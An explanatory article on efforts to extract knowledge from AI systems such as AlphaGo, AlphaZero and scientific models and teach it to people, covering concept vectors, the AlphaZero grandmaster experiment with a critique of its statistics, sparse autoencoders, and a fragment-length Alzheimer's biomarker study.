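# Teaching people what AI systems have learned, and checking whether AI use erodes human understanding

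## What AI systems know that people do not

The human-AI knowledge gap is what an AI system knows or represents that people do not. Programs play chess and Go better than any person and predict the folded shapes of proteins. In physics, neural networks trained on large data sets appear to pick up concepts that humans lack, according to the review *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025). Researchers try to close the gap by finding such knowledge inside the systems, putting it into words or examples, and teaching it to people. They also check whether people who rely on capable AI end up understanding less. Much of this work belongs to interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models and why they produce the outputs they do, and the rest comes from research on how people learn.

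### Move 37

The best-known example comes from Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from DeepMind (now Google DeepMind), beat Lee Sedol, a winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one in Seoul. Move 37 of the second game, played by AlphaGo, baffled the professionals watching. It looked like a shoulder hit, a familiar shape, but was farther from the edge than players normally put one. A viewer recalls in *What was so great about Move 37*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, that the commentator Michael Redmond placed the stone on the demonstration board and then moved it, assuming that someone had entered the move wrongly. Lee took nearly 15 minutes to reply. Google's account of the match put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000.

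AlphaGo combined a search program with two neural networks. A neural network is a large mathematical function made of layers of simple arithmetic units, and training adjusts the units' settings to improve the outputs. AlphaGo's policy network proposed moves, and its value network predicted the winner from a position. The developers first trained the system on thousands of expert games and then had it play against versions of itself, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page. This self-play is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward (here, for winning), and shifts towards the actions that bring more reward.

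Imitating people alone would have steered AlphaGo away from move 37, because a human was very unlikely to play it. *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* explains that the move needed a very high estimated value to outweigh that tiny probability. AlphaGo based this estimate on predictions of who would win.

*From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026), a retrospective by DeepMind's chief executive, calls move 37 decisive because about a hundred moves later the stone stood exactly where AlphaGo needed it. But the main developer of KataGo, a later Go program, writes in the LessWrong discussion that stronger modern programs show little change in the balance of the game around move 37, that Lee's answer was fine, and that AlphaGo had other moves about as good. The developer's assessment deserves more weight than the claim that the move was decisive, since anyone can download KataGo and repeat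 the analysis.

The developer adds that a recent KataGo network gives the move a probability of about 25% before any search. A network can therefore find it without looking ahead. The professionals of 2016 lacked a feel for which shapes would prove useful fifty or a hundred moves later, but people can acquire that kind of feel.

### Two overlapping sets

In a 2022 keynote, Been Kim, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, used move 37 to illustrate a picture of two partly overlapping circles, one containing everything humans can represent and the other everything machines can represent (AIhub, *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2*, 2022). Kim's stated goal was to make the overlap larger. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), which Kim co-wrote, puts the picture into set notation. H stands for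 the human's concepts and knowledge and the capabilities they enable, and M for the machine's. Here, a machine "knows" something if it carries the information and can use it, whether or not it is conscious.

The shared region, M∩H, includes much of ordinary chess. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned chess from the rules and self-play alone, with no reward for playing like a human. Yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be accurately predicted from its network's internal numbers.

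The Seoul match also gives an example of H−M, what only humans know. In the fourth game Lee played move 78, which Google also rated a 1 in 10,000 choice, and went on to win. For more everyday examples from vision, *HumanSightBench* (2026) collects 2,876 short questions about images that people find easy and current models often get wrong, covering skills from reading text to visual tracking. The size of H−M depends heavily on the model. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared people with 20 models on 960 image questions, and individual models missed as many as 353. But of 518 questions that people answered correctly when they knew the question in advance and had unlimited time, only two were missed by nine or more of the eleven strong models.

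In 2016, at least, move 37 belonged to M−H, the knowledge that only machines have. But a model can answer a question that people get wrong without having such knowledge. In the same image study, each model correctly answered between 32 and 71 questions that the human consensus got wrong. For the strong models, about three quarters of these came from three sets of questions that often depend on fine detail, and Kang and colleagues suspect that people could not make out small objects on a fixed-size screen. If so, enlarging the images might close the gap without teaching people a new concept.

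The boundary between what AI systems know and what people know also moves. In May 2017 Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, opened a game against AlphaGo with a corner move that AlphaGo often played but humans rarely did (Hassabis and Silver, 2017, *AlphaGo's next move*). But players can copy a move without understanding it. One amateur in the LessWrong discussion says that some openings have almost vanished at his level because players have heard that they are now bad, and that he and his peers lack the skill to see why. It is hard to say that H has grown in this case, even though their play has changed.

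Every study has to choose whose knowledge counts as H. A grandmaster's H includes much that a club player's does not. Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because its long history gives a usable estimate of what people collectively know. Most sciences lack a comparable record, so it is harder to defend a claim that a machine's concept is new to humanity.

### How a network holds a concept

People cannot read what a neural network has learned as a list of facts. While the network processes an input, each layer computes a row of numbers, called its activations. A layer with *d* units produces *d* numbers, so it represents each input, such as a board position or a photograph, as a point in a *d*-dimensional space.

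Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge. It has to be useful for some task, and it has to be minimal, with irrelevant information stripped away. Their example is a beak: someone who grasps the concept can use it to identify birds. They then assume, as many interpretability researchers do, that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, its concept vector. If *z* is the list of activations and *v* the concept vector, then the product

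*v·z* = *v*₁*z*₁ + *v*₂*z*₂ + … + *v*ₐ*z*ₐ (with *a* = *d*, the number of units)

should be higher when the concept is present than when it is absent. Schut and colleagues call the assumption strong, and accept that it may overlook concepts with a more complicated form. It has nonetheless worked in many kinds of network.

Kim's earlier method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, shows one way to find such a vector. A researcher collects pictures of striped things, feeds them to an image network, and finds the direction in its activations that corresponds to stripes. The researcher can then test whether the network's "zebra" classification is sensitive to that direction. This method starts from a concept that a person already has, so it maps the shared region. Exploring M−H requires a method that finds candidate directions without human labels, such as the one developed in the AlphaZero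 study.

The same vocabulary applies to language models, the neural networks behind chatbots. They learn to predict the next piece of text across a vast body of writing, and most then go through reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. The training signal affects where M−H is likely to appear. Predicting human writing keeps a model close to H, at least at first, but a reward for winning a game or solving a problem does not, which makes AlphaZero a natural place to look for M−H.

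### Where superhuman skill comes from

Schut and colleagues list three possible sources of superhuman performance: sheer computing power, new ways of reasoning over existing knowledge, and knowledge that people do not have. They set computing power aside.

Teaching cannot pass on an advantage that depends on a computer's speed. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, evaluated 200 million positions per second, according to Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player*. A pupil can follow that procedure in principle but gains nothing from it, because a human brain cannot be taught to work that fast. People can, however, learn a new way of reasoning. If a program weighs familiar chess ideas against each other in an unfamiliar way, a player who already knows the ideas can learn the new weighting. People can also learn new knowledge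 from a program if they have enough background to understand it.

Real systems mix these sources, which makes it hard to tell which one produced a given result. KataGo's developer describes modern Go programs as far better than people at judging quiet positions with many plausible moves, and weakest at long, sharp sequences where one mistake loses. Professionals still sometimes out-calculate them there. Turning off the search is a useful check. A move that the network favours without search, as KataGo's network favours move 37, reflects something the network has learned, while a move that appears only after a deep search may come from the search alone.

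Even then, the result of a search can be easy to teach. Hassabis says AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind coding agent, had a "Move 37 moment" when it found a new way to multiply matrices. The person who opened the LessWrong discussion thinks AlphaEvolve succeeded by trying variations for a very long time, without special insight. Both could be right. However AlphaEvolve found the method, a person can learn it step by step, but may be no better at finding the next one.

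### Understanding the model and understanding the world

"Understanding AI" can mean understanding what a model will do and what inside it produces that behaviour. It can also mean understanding what the model has learned about subjects such as chess, proteins or disease. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) distinguishes between model and world in this way, and notes that readers easily mistake explanations of a model for causal statements about the world.

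When a bank uses a model to decide on loans, the explanation that the model would have approved a loan at a higher income also means that the applicant would have received the loan at that income. But with a model that predicts illness from blood tests, changing one number might flip the prediction without helping the patient.

Success looks different for each goal. For the model, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) proposes a measure it calls explanation utility:

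P(correct prediction | with explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation)

To test what a person knows about a model, researchers can ask them to predict its behaviour on cases set aside for the test. If the knowledge is about the world, the test should measure whether the person now does the task better alone. Someone could predict every move AlphaGo makes without knowing why the moves are good, or become a stronger player by studying its games and still be poor at predicting its moves.

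Tools for understanding the model have a mixed record. Kim (2023), in *Chasing my dreams to communicate with machines*, a Stanford lecture, warned of a gap between what machines know and what people think they know. Some popular tools score each part of an input by how much it contributed to the output. Kim presented a theorem about a class of them that includes the widely used SHAP and integrated gradients. When people use these scores to infer how a model behaves near a single input, the theorem gives

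p(true positive) ≤ 1 − p(true negative)

The method is no more likely to report an effect when one exists than when none does, so it does no better than random guessing. A score of zero for a feature does not show that the model ignores it.

Learning about the world through a model also requires an inference from the model to the phenomenon. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses the term "microscope AI" for training a network on a data set and then interpreting the network to see what it learned. What it learned may be a quirk of the data. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) argues that valid inferences about real phenomena are possible, but that without further assumptions they reveal only associations, not causes.

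Extracting chess concepts from AlphaZero, interpreting scientific or medical models, learning from an AI's moves or advice, and training models to tutor are all meant to help people understand the world. Other tasks also help people understand the models themselves. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *Position*, propose new words for concepts that humans and machines do not share. People could use these words to control a model or to learn from it. Agentic interpretability, where a model explains itself in conversation while keeping track of what the user knows, aims first at understanding the model. Anyone testing what people have learned or lost has to decide which kind of understanding to test, since a gain in one is weak evidence of a gain in the other.

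### What a learner can reach

Some of M−H may be too far from what people know for anyone to learn it. The psychologist Lev Vygotsky used the term "zone of proximal development" for the tasks that a learner can't yet do alone but can do with help from a teacher or a more capable peer. Teaching wastes the learner's time if the task is easier than this, and fails if it is harder. Schut and colleagues cited this idea when they tried to teach AlphaZero's concepts to four top grandmasters, reasoning that the strongest players might be able to learn them even if no one else could.

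The kind of guidance also matters, because people can learn some concepts through practice that they could not learn from an explanation. KataGo's developer doubts that anyone can usefully explain move 37 in words, because it rests on a preference for some positions over others, but thinks today's professionals may have absorbed different intuitions by practising with programs and getting rapid feedback.

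It is an open question whether everything in M−H lies within somebody's zone. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses the term Explanatory Optimism for the view that any machine knowledge can become human knowledge. If that view is wrong, or if nobody works to make the knowledge understandable, people may come to live in a world built on knowledge that no human understands. Success with four grandmasters in one game shows only that some of the gap can close.

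Closing this gap takes several tasks, roughly in order. Researchers have to find a concept in the model and show that people lack it. They have to put it into words, or into examples where words fail, and then teach it. Then they have to test learners on new problems without the machine. The amateurs who dropped an opening on a program's authority would probably struggle with such a test. Researchers also have to check whether people are losing knowledge they already have. A player who can always consult the program can stop practising the judgement it supplies, so H can shrink while M grows.

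## Extracting new chess concepts from AlphaZero and teaching them to grandmasters

Schut and colleagues first posted their AlphaZero study in 2023 and published it in PNAS in 2025. They searched the network for candidate concepts, kept the few that a weaker network could learn from and that human games did not seem to contain, and tried to teach some of those to four grandmasters. The study covers every step from the network's activations to a person's test score, so a reader can check how strong the evidence is at each step.

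### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

The method builds on earlier work that looked for human chess concepts in AlphaZero. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), Thomas McGrath and colleagues, including former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, wrote human chess concepts as functions of a position. The function for the bishop pair, for example, gives 1 if the player to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. They programmed 116 concepts themselves and took others from Stockfish 8, a chess engine with hand-written evaluation rules. For each concept, they fitted a linear probe, which predicts the concept's value from a weighted sum of one layer's activations. They fitted each probe on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested it on new positions.

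They repeated this for every layer and for copies of the network saved throughout training. Many concepts were hard to predict until about 32,000 training steps, after which accuracy rose quickly. The network's implicit piece values settled near the conventional ones after about 128,000 steps, and material began to matter in its evaluations before king safety or mobility did. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it to choose moves.

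Probe accuracy typically stopped rising about halfway through the network's 20 blocks of layers. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the later blocks either select the move or compute features that are not on the researchers' list of concepts. When they split the activations into components without using human labels, they could not explain most of those in the later layers.

AlphaZero's opening preferences also developed differently from those of human players. In the earliest recorded games, people overwhelmingly opened by pushing the king's pawn two squares, and first moves became more varied over five centuries. AlphaZero began with all first moves about equally likely and narrowed its choice. Its preferences differed between training runs. Many players today consider two of Black's replies in the Ruy Lopez opening equally good, but one run gave the first a probability of 93%, while another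 gave the second 89%. A preference found in one copy of AlphaZero may therefore be an accident of its training rather than a fact about chess.

The 2022 study ended by asking whether researchers could go beyond finding human knowledge and learn something new.

### Finding candidate concepts

AlphaZero uses a single network to produce both the move probabilities (the policy) and the predicted result (the value), whereas AlphaGo used two. Monte Carlo tree search applies the network repeatedly to possible continuations, building a tree of moves and replies. McGrath and colleagues studied only the network, while Schut and colleagues also used the tree because it contains both the line of play AlphaZero chose and the lines it rejected.

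Schut and colleagues first had to decide which layers to search. They ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network, and counted how many independent directions each set of activations covered. At layer 19, the counts were 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games. At layer 23, in the part of the network that produces the policy, they were 6,771 and 6,544. The counts for the raw inputs were almost the same (728 and 730). They took the surplus as a sign that AlphaZero's games contain concepts that human games lack, and concentrated on those two layers. However, the surplus may instead arise because the network learned from AlphaZero's own games and encodes the kinds of position found in them in finer detail.

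The researchers looked for concepts in positions from AlphaZero's games where two versions of the network favoured different moves. The versions differed by 75 points of Elo, the standard chess rating, so the stronger one should score about 61% against the weaker. Any difference between them arose late in training and is more likely to be complex.

The search handles static and dynamic concepts differently. A static concept, such as the bishop pair, is visible in a single position. Given positions that contain it, researchers can look for a vector *v* that satisfies *v·z* ≥ 0 for each position's activations *z*. Schut and colleagues used static concepts only to check that their method could recover concepts people already know. The new concepts are all dynamic, which means they appear over a sequence of positions and give a player a reason for a plan, such as making the pieces more active.

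To find one, the method compares the line that the search chose with a line that it valued less or explored less. Write *z*ₜ⁺ for the activations after *t* moves of the chosen line and *z*ₜ⁻ for those after *t* moves of the worse line. The method then solves this problem:

minimise ‖*v*‖₁ such that *v·z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v·z*ₜ⁻ for all *t* ≤ *T*

Here *T* is the length of the line, and ‖*v*‖₁, the L1 norm, is the sum of the absolute values of the vector's entries. Minimising this sum tends to set most entries to exactly zero, so the concept depends on only a few units. Schut and colleagues use this to implement their requirement that a concept be minimal. The problem is convex, so a solver cannot get stuck in a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall.

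The method adapts the formula to chess in several ways. Some plans work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, and for these the inequality is reversed. If a concept matters only to the side carrying out the plan, the constraints apply only to every second position. The method ignores pairs of lines that the search rated about equally, since the choice between them may be arbitrary. It also adds worse lines that branch off one or more moves into the chosen line, so fewer vectors fit by chance.

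The constraints as printed contain no margin, so the zero vector satisfies all of them by making both sides zero. It also has the smallest possible norm, so it would be the solution. A working version must exclude it, such as by requiring a minimum gap between the two scores. The example below uses a gap of 1, a simplification that does not come from the study.

Suppose a layer has only two units, and comparing the chosen line with a worse one at two points gives these differences in activations (chosen minus worse):

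- (0.5, −0.1)
- (0.6, 0.4)

The vector *v* = (*v*₁, *v*₂) must score at least 1 on both, so 0.5*v*₁ − 0.1*v*₂ ≥ 1 and 0.6*v*₁ + 0.4*v*₂ ≥ 1. The solution with the smallest L1 norm is (2, 0), which scores 1.0 and 1.2 and has a norm of 2. Using the second unit always makes the norm larger. If *v*₂ is positive, the first inequality forces *v*₁ to grow too. If *v*₂ is negative, each further decrease of 1 lets *v*₁ shrink by at most 0.2, so the norm rises by at least 0.8. Minimising the ordinary length of the vector would instead give about (1.92, −0.38), which uses both units.

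The vector can now sort new positions. If the chosen and worse lines in another game differ by (0.3, 0.9), the score is 0.6, and the position is a candidate example of the concept. A difference of (−0.2, 0.8) scores −0.4, which rules the position out. Schut and colleagues call the positions that pass "prototypes". The real method requires the chosen line to score at least as high as the worse line at every depth.

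Finding such a vector is weak evidence of a concept. Layer 19 has 16,384 units, and when there are fewer constraints than units, some vector almost always satisfies them all. Many of the vectors will describe a quirk of one position, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge, so identifying concepts depends mostly on the filters.

### Filtering for teachability and novelty

The teachability filter tests whether a concept helps a weaker player. That player, the student, is an earlier copy of AlphaZero, and the teacher is the finished program. For each concept, Schut and colleagues wanted a student that had learned chess but not the concept, so they picked the latest saved copy whose best move matched the teacher's in fewer than 20% of the concept's test positions.

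The researchers randomly split the prototypes into a training set and a test set. They trained the student to match the teacher's move probabilities on the training set by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. They then measured how often the student and teacher chose the same move on the test set. For comparison, they trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games, labelled by the same teacher.

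Student networks that trained on a concept's prototypes learned to solve new prototypes of that concept faster than those that trained on random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, they reached a level that would have taken between 10,000 and 250,000 training iterations of self-play. But they also improved more on random positions, which suggests that the prototypes were better training material for chess in general, not only for the concept they were supposed to teach.

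Schut and colleagues report that this stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. They give this figure for the choice of student and do not say how many concepts a student trained on but failed to learn.

The novelty filter compares the concept with human games. Schut and colleagues used singular value decomposition, which finds a set of perpendicular directions that together describe a collection of data. They computed one set of directions from the activations for AlphaZero's games and another from those for human games. Then they rebuilt each concept vector as closely as possible from *k* directions of each set, and defined:

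novelty = error using the human directions − error using AlphaZero's directions

For example, a concept vector might be (2, 1). If human games vary only along the first coordinate, the closest vector they allow is (2, 0), with an error of 1. If AlphaZero's games vary along both coordinates, they reproduce the concept exactly, so the error is 0 and the novelty is 1.

A concept passed the novelty filter only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error for every value of *k* tested. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had survived the teachability filter. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the teachability filter, and 17 or 18 would pass both.

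The measure compares AlphaZero's concepts with the games grandmasters have played, which show only part of what they know. A strong player may understand an idea but avoid it because it is too risky to calculate during a game. The human directions also come from AlphaZero's network, so the measure can only capture human ideas that this network represents.

### The concepts on the board

In one prototype, White's queen and rooks point at a weakened Black king on f8. Most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero moves its queen back to c1 and starts regrouping its pieces on the other side of the board. This reduces the pressure on the king and gives Black time to reorganise, but no other plan keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as moving pieces dynamically across the whole board, and warn that any such label oversimplifies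 it.

In a position illustrating another concept, the grandmaster developed White's bishop directly to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first plays the bishop to g5, which provokes Black into pushing a pawn from h7 to h6, and then retreats it to e3. The resulting position differs only in that Black's pawn is on h6. A few moves later, White can give up the queen, worth nine points by the usual count, for a knight and a bishop, together worth six. This sacrifice leaves White better because the pawn on h6 makes Black's king vulnerable, but it would lose if the pawn were still on h7.

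In a second puzzle for this concept, AlphaZero plays a quiet queen move to d2, preparing to sacrifice a pawn on b4, in front of White's own king, where players normally avoid opening lines. Schut and colleagues admit that it is not obvious what the two puzzles have in common. They looked for an answer by graphing how strongly the concept's vector was connected with those of human concepts, and found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces. Those are ordinary chess ideas, so anything new must lie in how AlphaZero combines them and when it applies them.

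### The grandmaster experiment

The four participants were all current or former world champions of some kind. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. The published scores are anonymous.

Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. In phase 1, they chose a move in every position and wrote down their thinking. In phase 2, they saw the same positions again with the lines that AlphaZero's search selected. In phase 3, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. They never received names or descriptions of the concepts, so they had to pick up the patterns from the examples. Each saw between 36 and 48 puzzles, a total that evidently counts the phase 1 puzzles twice. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

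| Grandmaster | Phase 1 | Phase 3 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

(For the fourth grandmaster the article prints a gain of 6%, which is what 7 of 16 would give.)

Together, the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). The first grandmaster gave five of the 11 additional correct answers. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. On the concept with the bishop move to g5, the grandmaster went from zero correct answers out of four to two out of four.

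The participants commented warmly, calling ideas "clever" and "very nice", and some moves "something new" or "not natural". One described a position as very complicated, and after seeing a solution, a participant said the idea was "hard to spot". These remarks support the claim that the plans surprised excellent players. They are weaker evidence that the players could use the ideas afterwards, which only the phase 3 scores measure.

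### Did the grandmasters learn the concepts?

The phase 3 puzzles were new, so nobody could answer them from memory. Schut and colleagues also assigned puzzles to the two phases at random, so neither phase was harder by design. But with four puzzles per concept, one batch can easily be harder than the other by chance.

The article reports a statistically significant average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. The standard error estimates how much the average would vary by chance if the study were repeated, and this one appears to be too small. The gains are whole numbers of puzzles and total 11 across 13 concepts, with eight positive, three zero and two negative. Even with the least spread those figures allow, the usual formula gives a standard error of about 0.32. The average gain could then plausibly be anything from 0.2 to 1.5 puzzles, which is still above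 zero but less certain than reported. A cruder test counts only whether scores rose or fell. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur about 11% of the time.

A more serious problem is that the study had no control group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles and then took the same test. The improvement could come from practice with the format, or from learning what sort of answer AlphaZero tends to give. After a dozen solutions in which the natural move is wrong, a player may start looking for a strange quiet move everywhere. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but reply that players at this level search for unusual ideas anyway and are harder to influence in this way. That is reasonable, but they did not test it. Their student networks are a reason for caution, because after studying prototypes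 they improved on random positions too.

A crossover design could settle the matter. Half the players would study one concept, half would study another, and everyone would take a test on both. If people learn the concept itself, each group should improve mainly on the concept it studied. The puzzles from the experiment are public, so other researchers could run this test with a larger group of strong players. They could not repeat the concept extraction, because AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary.

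The Lichess post raises a different doubt, suggesting that grandmasters often know the relevant idea and see it in the position, but reject the move because they miss something several moves later. AlphaZero calculates better, so the players may lack calculation rather than a concept. The bishop example fits this explanation well, because provoking a pawn move to weaken the king is an old idea, and the hard part is seeing that a queen sacrifice four moves later works. However, Schut and colleagues selected positions where two versions of the network disagreed before any search, so learned judgement played some part in the selection, although they took the solutions from the search. Giving the players the critical line and asking them only to judge the final position would help separate the two explanations.

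The method assumes that a concept is a single direction in activation space. A prototype only has to satisfy the inequalities, so positions grouped under the same vector can have little in common from a human point of view. Each vector also represents only one concept, although a plan may depend on several. Better scores on unseen puzzles suggest that at least some vectors group positions in a way people can learn from, but they do not show that the player learned the same thing the vector encodes.

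Nobody checked the grandmasters' later games or tested them again after a few weeks, so knowledge transfer, in the sense of a lasting gain in what a person can do alone, remains untested here. One participant, Kramnik, already knew AlphaZero's play from analysing it for the 2022 study. Schut and colleagues call the human study preliminary and the result a proof of concept, which is about right. Later papers omit these qualifications. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), for instance, lists the finding in its review of earlier work as "machine-specific concepts transferable to humans".

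### Follow-up work on chess engines

Later researchers have mostly used networks that anyone can download. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) extends the idea of dynamic concepts to Leela Chess Zero, the open-source counterpart of AlphaZero. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that represents activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. It learns many features at once, whereas the original method solves a separate problem for each concept.

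In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) adapted the sparse concept vector to a different kind of engine, a transformer that plays at grandmaster level without search. Transformers are the type of network behind most language models. The researchers looked for six human concepts, such as control of the centre and knights on secure outposts. Their vectors recognised the concepts with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but with only 50% to 65% accuracy by layer 15 of 18, which is little better than guessing.

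Lomasov and colleagues also tested probes fitted on ordinary chess on 240 expert-labelled positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting pieces and so makes memorised openings useless. The probes did worse on these positions, and the researchers conclude that the engine relies on memorised patterns. They put the drop at 10–20%, but their detailed results show losses between 1 and 12 percentage points, depending on the concept and the type of probe.

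They describe the deeper layers as increasingly alien. Human concepts are harder to detect there, which is compatible with new concepts taking their place and supports the decision to search AlphaZero's late layers. But a layer close to the output may also just discard information that is no longer needed for choosing a move, which was one of the two explanations McGrath and colleagues offered in 2022. Low accuracy in detecting known concepts cannot show whether new concepts have replaced them or the layer has only discarded information.

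The newest work, *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026), tries to state an engine's ideas in words without using its activations. A language model proposes a motif as a short computer program that returns true or false for a position, for example "the player to move is ahead in material". Press and Golubev run the program on 100,000 positions that Stockfish rates as winning and 100,000 that it rates as losing, and keep the motif if it is true noticeably more often in the winning ones. To explain a move, their method, BinProp, picks the motifs that best separate positions reached after that move from positions reached after a weaker one. Schut and colleagues made the same contrast between better and worse lines, but used the network's activations instead of board positions.

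Press and Golubev's scoring rule is stricter than a simple test on unseen examples. A motif has to be true in new positions from the good line and false both in new positions from the bad line and in "nearby negatives", where the player starts along the good line but later throws the advantage away with a mistake. The score is the lowest of the three accuracies. For example, "Black has a pawn on d6" can sometimes separate good positions from bad ones, but it is still true in the nearby negatives, so it scores close to zero. Eight language models averaged 8% when simply asked for explanations and 24% with BinProp. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, went from 3% to 30%.

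Fifteen titled players then compared pairs of explanations without knowing which method had produced them. They preferred BinProp's in 60% of 232 choices, but the 95% confidence interval, 49% to 71%, barely includes 50%, so they may have had no real preference. Two players judging the same question agreed only 63% of the time. The study did not test whether reading the explanations helped anyone find better moves.

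The motifs are mostly familiar. Most of the models came up with material advantage and the bishop pair, two of the human concepts that McGrath and colleagues looked for in AlphaZero. A language model that describes positions in existing chess vocabulary is likely to stay close to what people already know. The nearby negatives may be more useful for teaching something new. A test for grandmasters could include positions that resemble a concept's prototypes but where the surprising quiet move throws away the advantage. A player who had learned only to distrust natural moves would get these positions wrong.

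## Finding new knowledge in scientific and medical models

In the chess study, AlphaZero's search could confirm that a surprising move was good. Biology and medicine have no equivalent check. If a model of blood samples relies on an unfamiliar pattern, the pattern may be a sign of disease or a result of how one hospital stored its samples, and no program can determine which.

Researchers first train a model to predict something that experts cannot, then find out what information it relies on. They state what they find as a falsifiable hypothesis and test it in the laboratory or on data not used in the earlier steps.

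Prediction is the first step because an accurate model shows that the data contain a pattern to find. Eye doctors know of no visible difference between male and female retinas. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (2021), clinicians trained a model on 84,743 photographs of the back of the eye, and it still identified the patient's sex correctly 86.5% of the time. The photographs must contain some difference, but the accuracy figure doesn't show what it is.

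### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as a longer list of mostly inactive features, work on scientific models as well as chess engines. A standard one needs only a large collection of activations, not pairs of better and worse lines of play. *PairSAE* (2026) gives the common form:

*h* = σ(*Ex* + *b*₁)  and  *x̂* = *Dh* + *b*₂

Here *x* is the list of activations, *h* is the list of features and *x̂* is an attempt to rebuild *x* from the features. The function σ removes negative values, and in some versions it keeps only the *k* largest. Training adjusts the matrices *E* and *D* and the offsets *b*₁ and *b*₂ to make *x̂* as close to *x* as possible while keeping few features active. Each column of *D* is a direction in the space of activations, so it is a candidate concept vector.

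Suppose a layer has two units and the autoencoder has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can rebuild the activations (3, 4) by adding 3 times the first direction to 4 times the second, or by taking 5 times the third. Both are exact, but training favours the second method because it uses one feature instead of two. If inputs often produce activations along (0.6, 0.8), that direction may stand for something that neither unit represents alone.

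Protein language models learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins. *InterPLM* (2024) expanded the 320 activations in each layer of a small model into 10,240 features. Thousands of these features matched things biologists recognise, such as binding sites, according to *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026). The 2026 paper describes a larger autoencoder with 16,384 features, exactly 64 of which are active for each amino acid. A system built on the language model GPT-5 wrote a biological description of every feature, including 2,984 for sites where other molecules bind and 1,189 for catalytic function.

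Describing a model's feature in existing vocabulary mostly shows what the model has learned that biologists already know. Getting from a feature to new knowledge takes more steps, and a case from Alzheimer's research includes most of them.

### From features to an Alzheimer's test

Dying cells release fragments of DNA into the blood. The company Prima Mente trained Pleiades, a model with 7 billion parameters, on human DNA sequences, including these fragments, and on data about methylation, the chemical tags that help control which genes are active. Its researchers then trained a classifier on Pleiades' activations to detect Alzheimer's disease, using blood from 81 people, about half of whom had been diagnosed.

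*Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, published by the interpretability company Goodfire in January 2026, describes how its researchers looked for the basis of these predictions. They first fitted probes to the last layer and found that the activations contained accurate information about both the methylation and the length of each fragment. To find out which of these the classifier used, they trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer and measured how strongly each feature affected the classification. Nine features accounted for most of the performance, and all nine tracked fragment length. The researchers had expected methylation to dominate because earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to methylation but not to fragment length.

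They turned this into a claim they could test without Pleiades. They computed seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, giving 2,478 candidates, and kept the 11 that were useful in at least 90 of 100 random resamplings of the training data. They combined the 11 into a prediction with a simple formula. Goodfire tested it on 25 people from a separate group of patients, who differed from the first group in age and in how doctors had diagnosed them.

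The results use a score called AUC, which is the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen patient above a randomly chosen healthy person. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Measures used | AUC in the new group | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Mix of cell types | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
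| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Fragment length probably predicts better than guessing. It is less certain that it generalises better than methylation, because the intervals overlap widely and a few different patients could change which one scores higher. The combined formula scored 0.51 on a set of Parkinson's patients. This counts against the formula detecting brain disease in general, although differences in how the laboratories handled blood could also explain the low score.

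Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length may reflect how the data were collected rather than the disease. It accurately describes the contribution as "hypothesis triage". Cancer researchers already measure fragment length, so the concept was not new, but Pleiades gave researchers a reason to try it on a disease where nobody had done so systematically.
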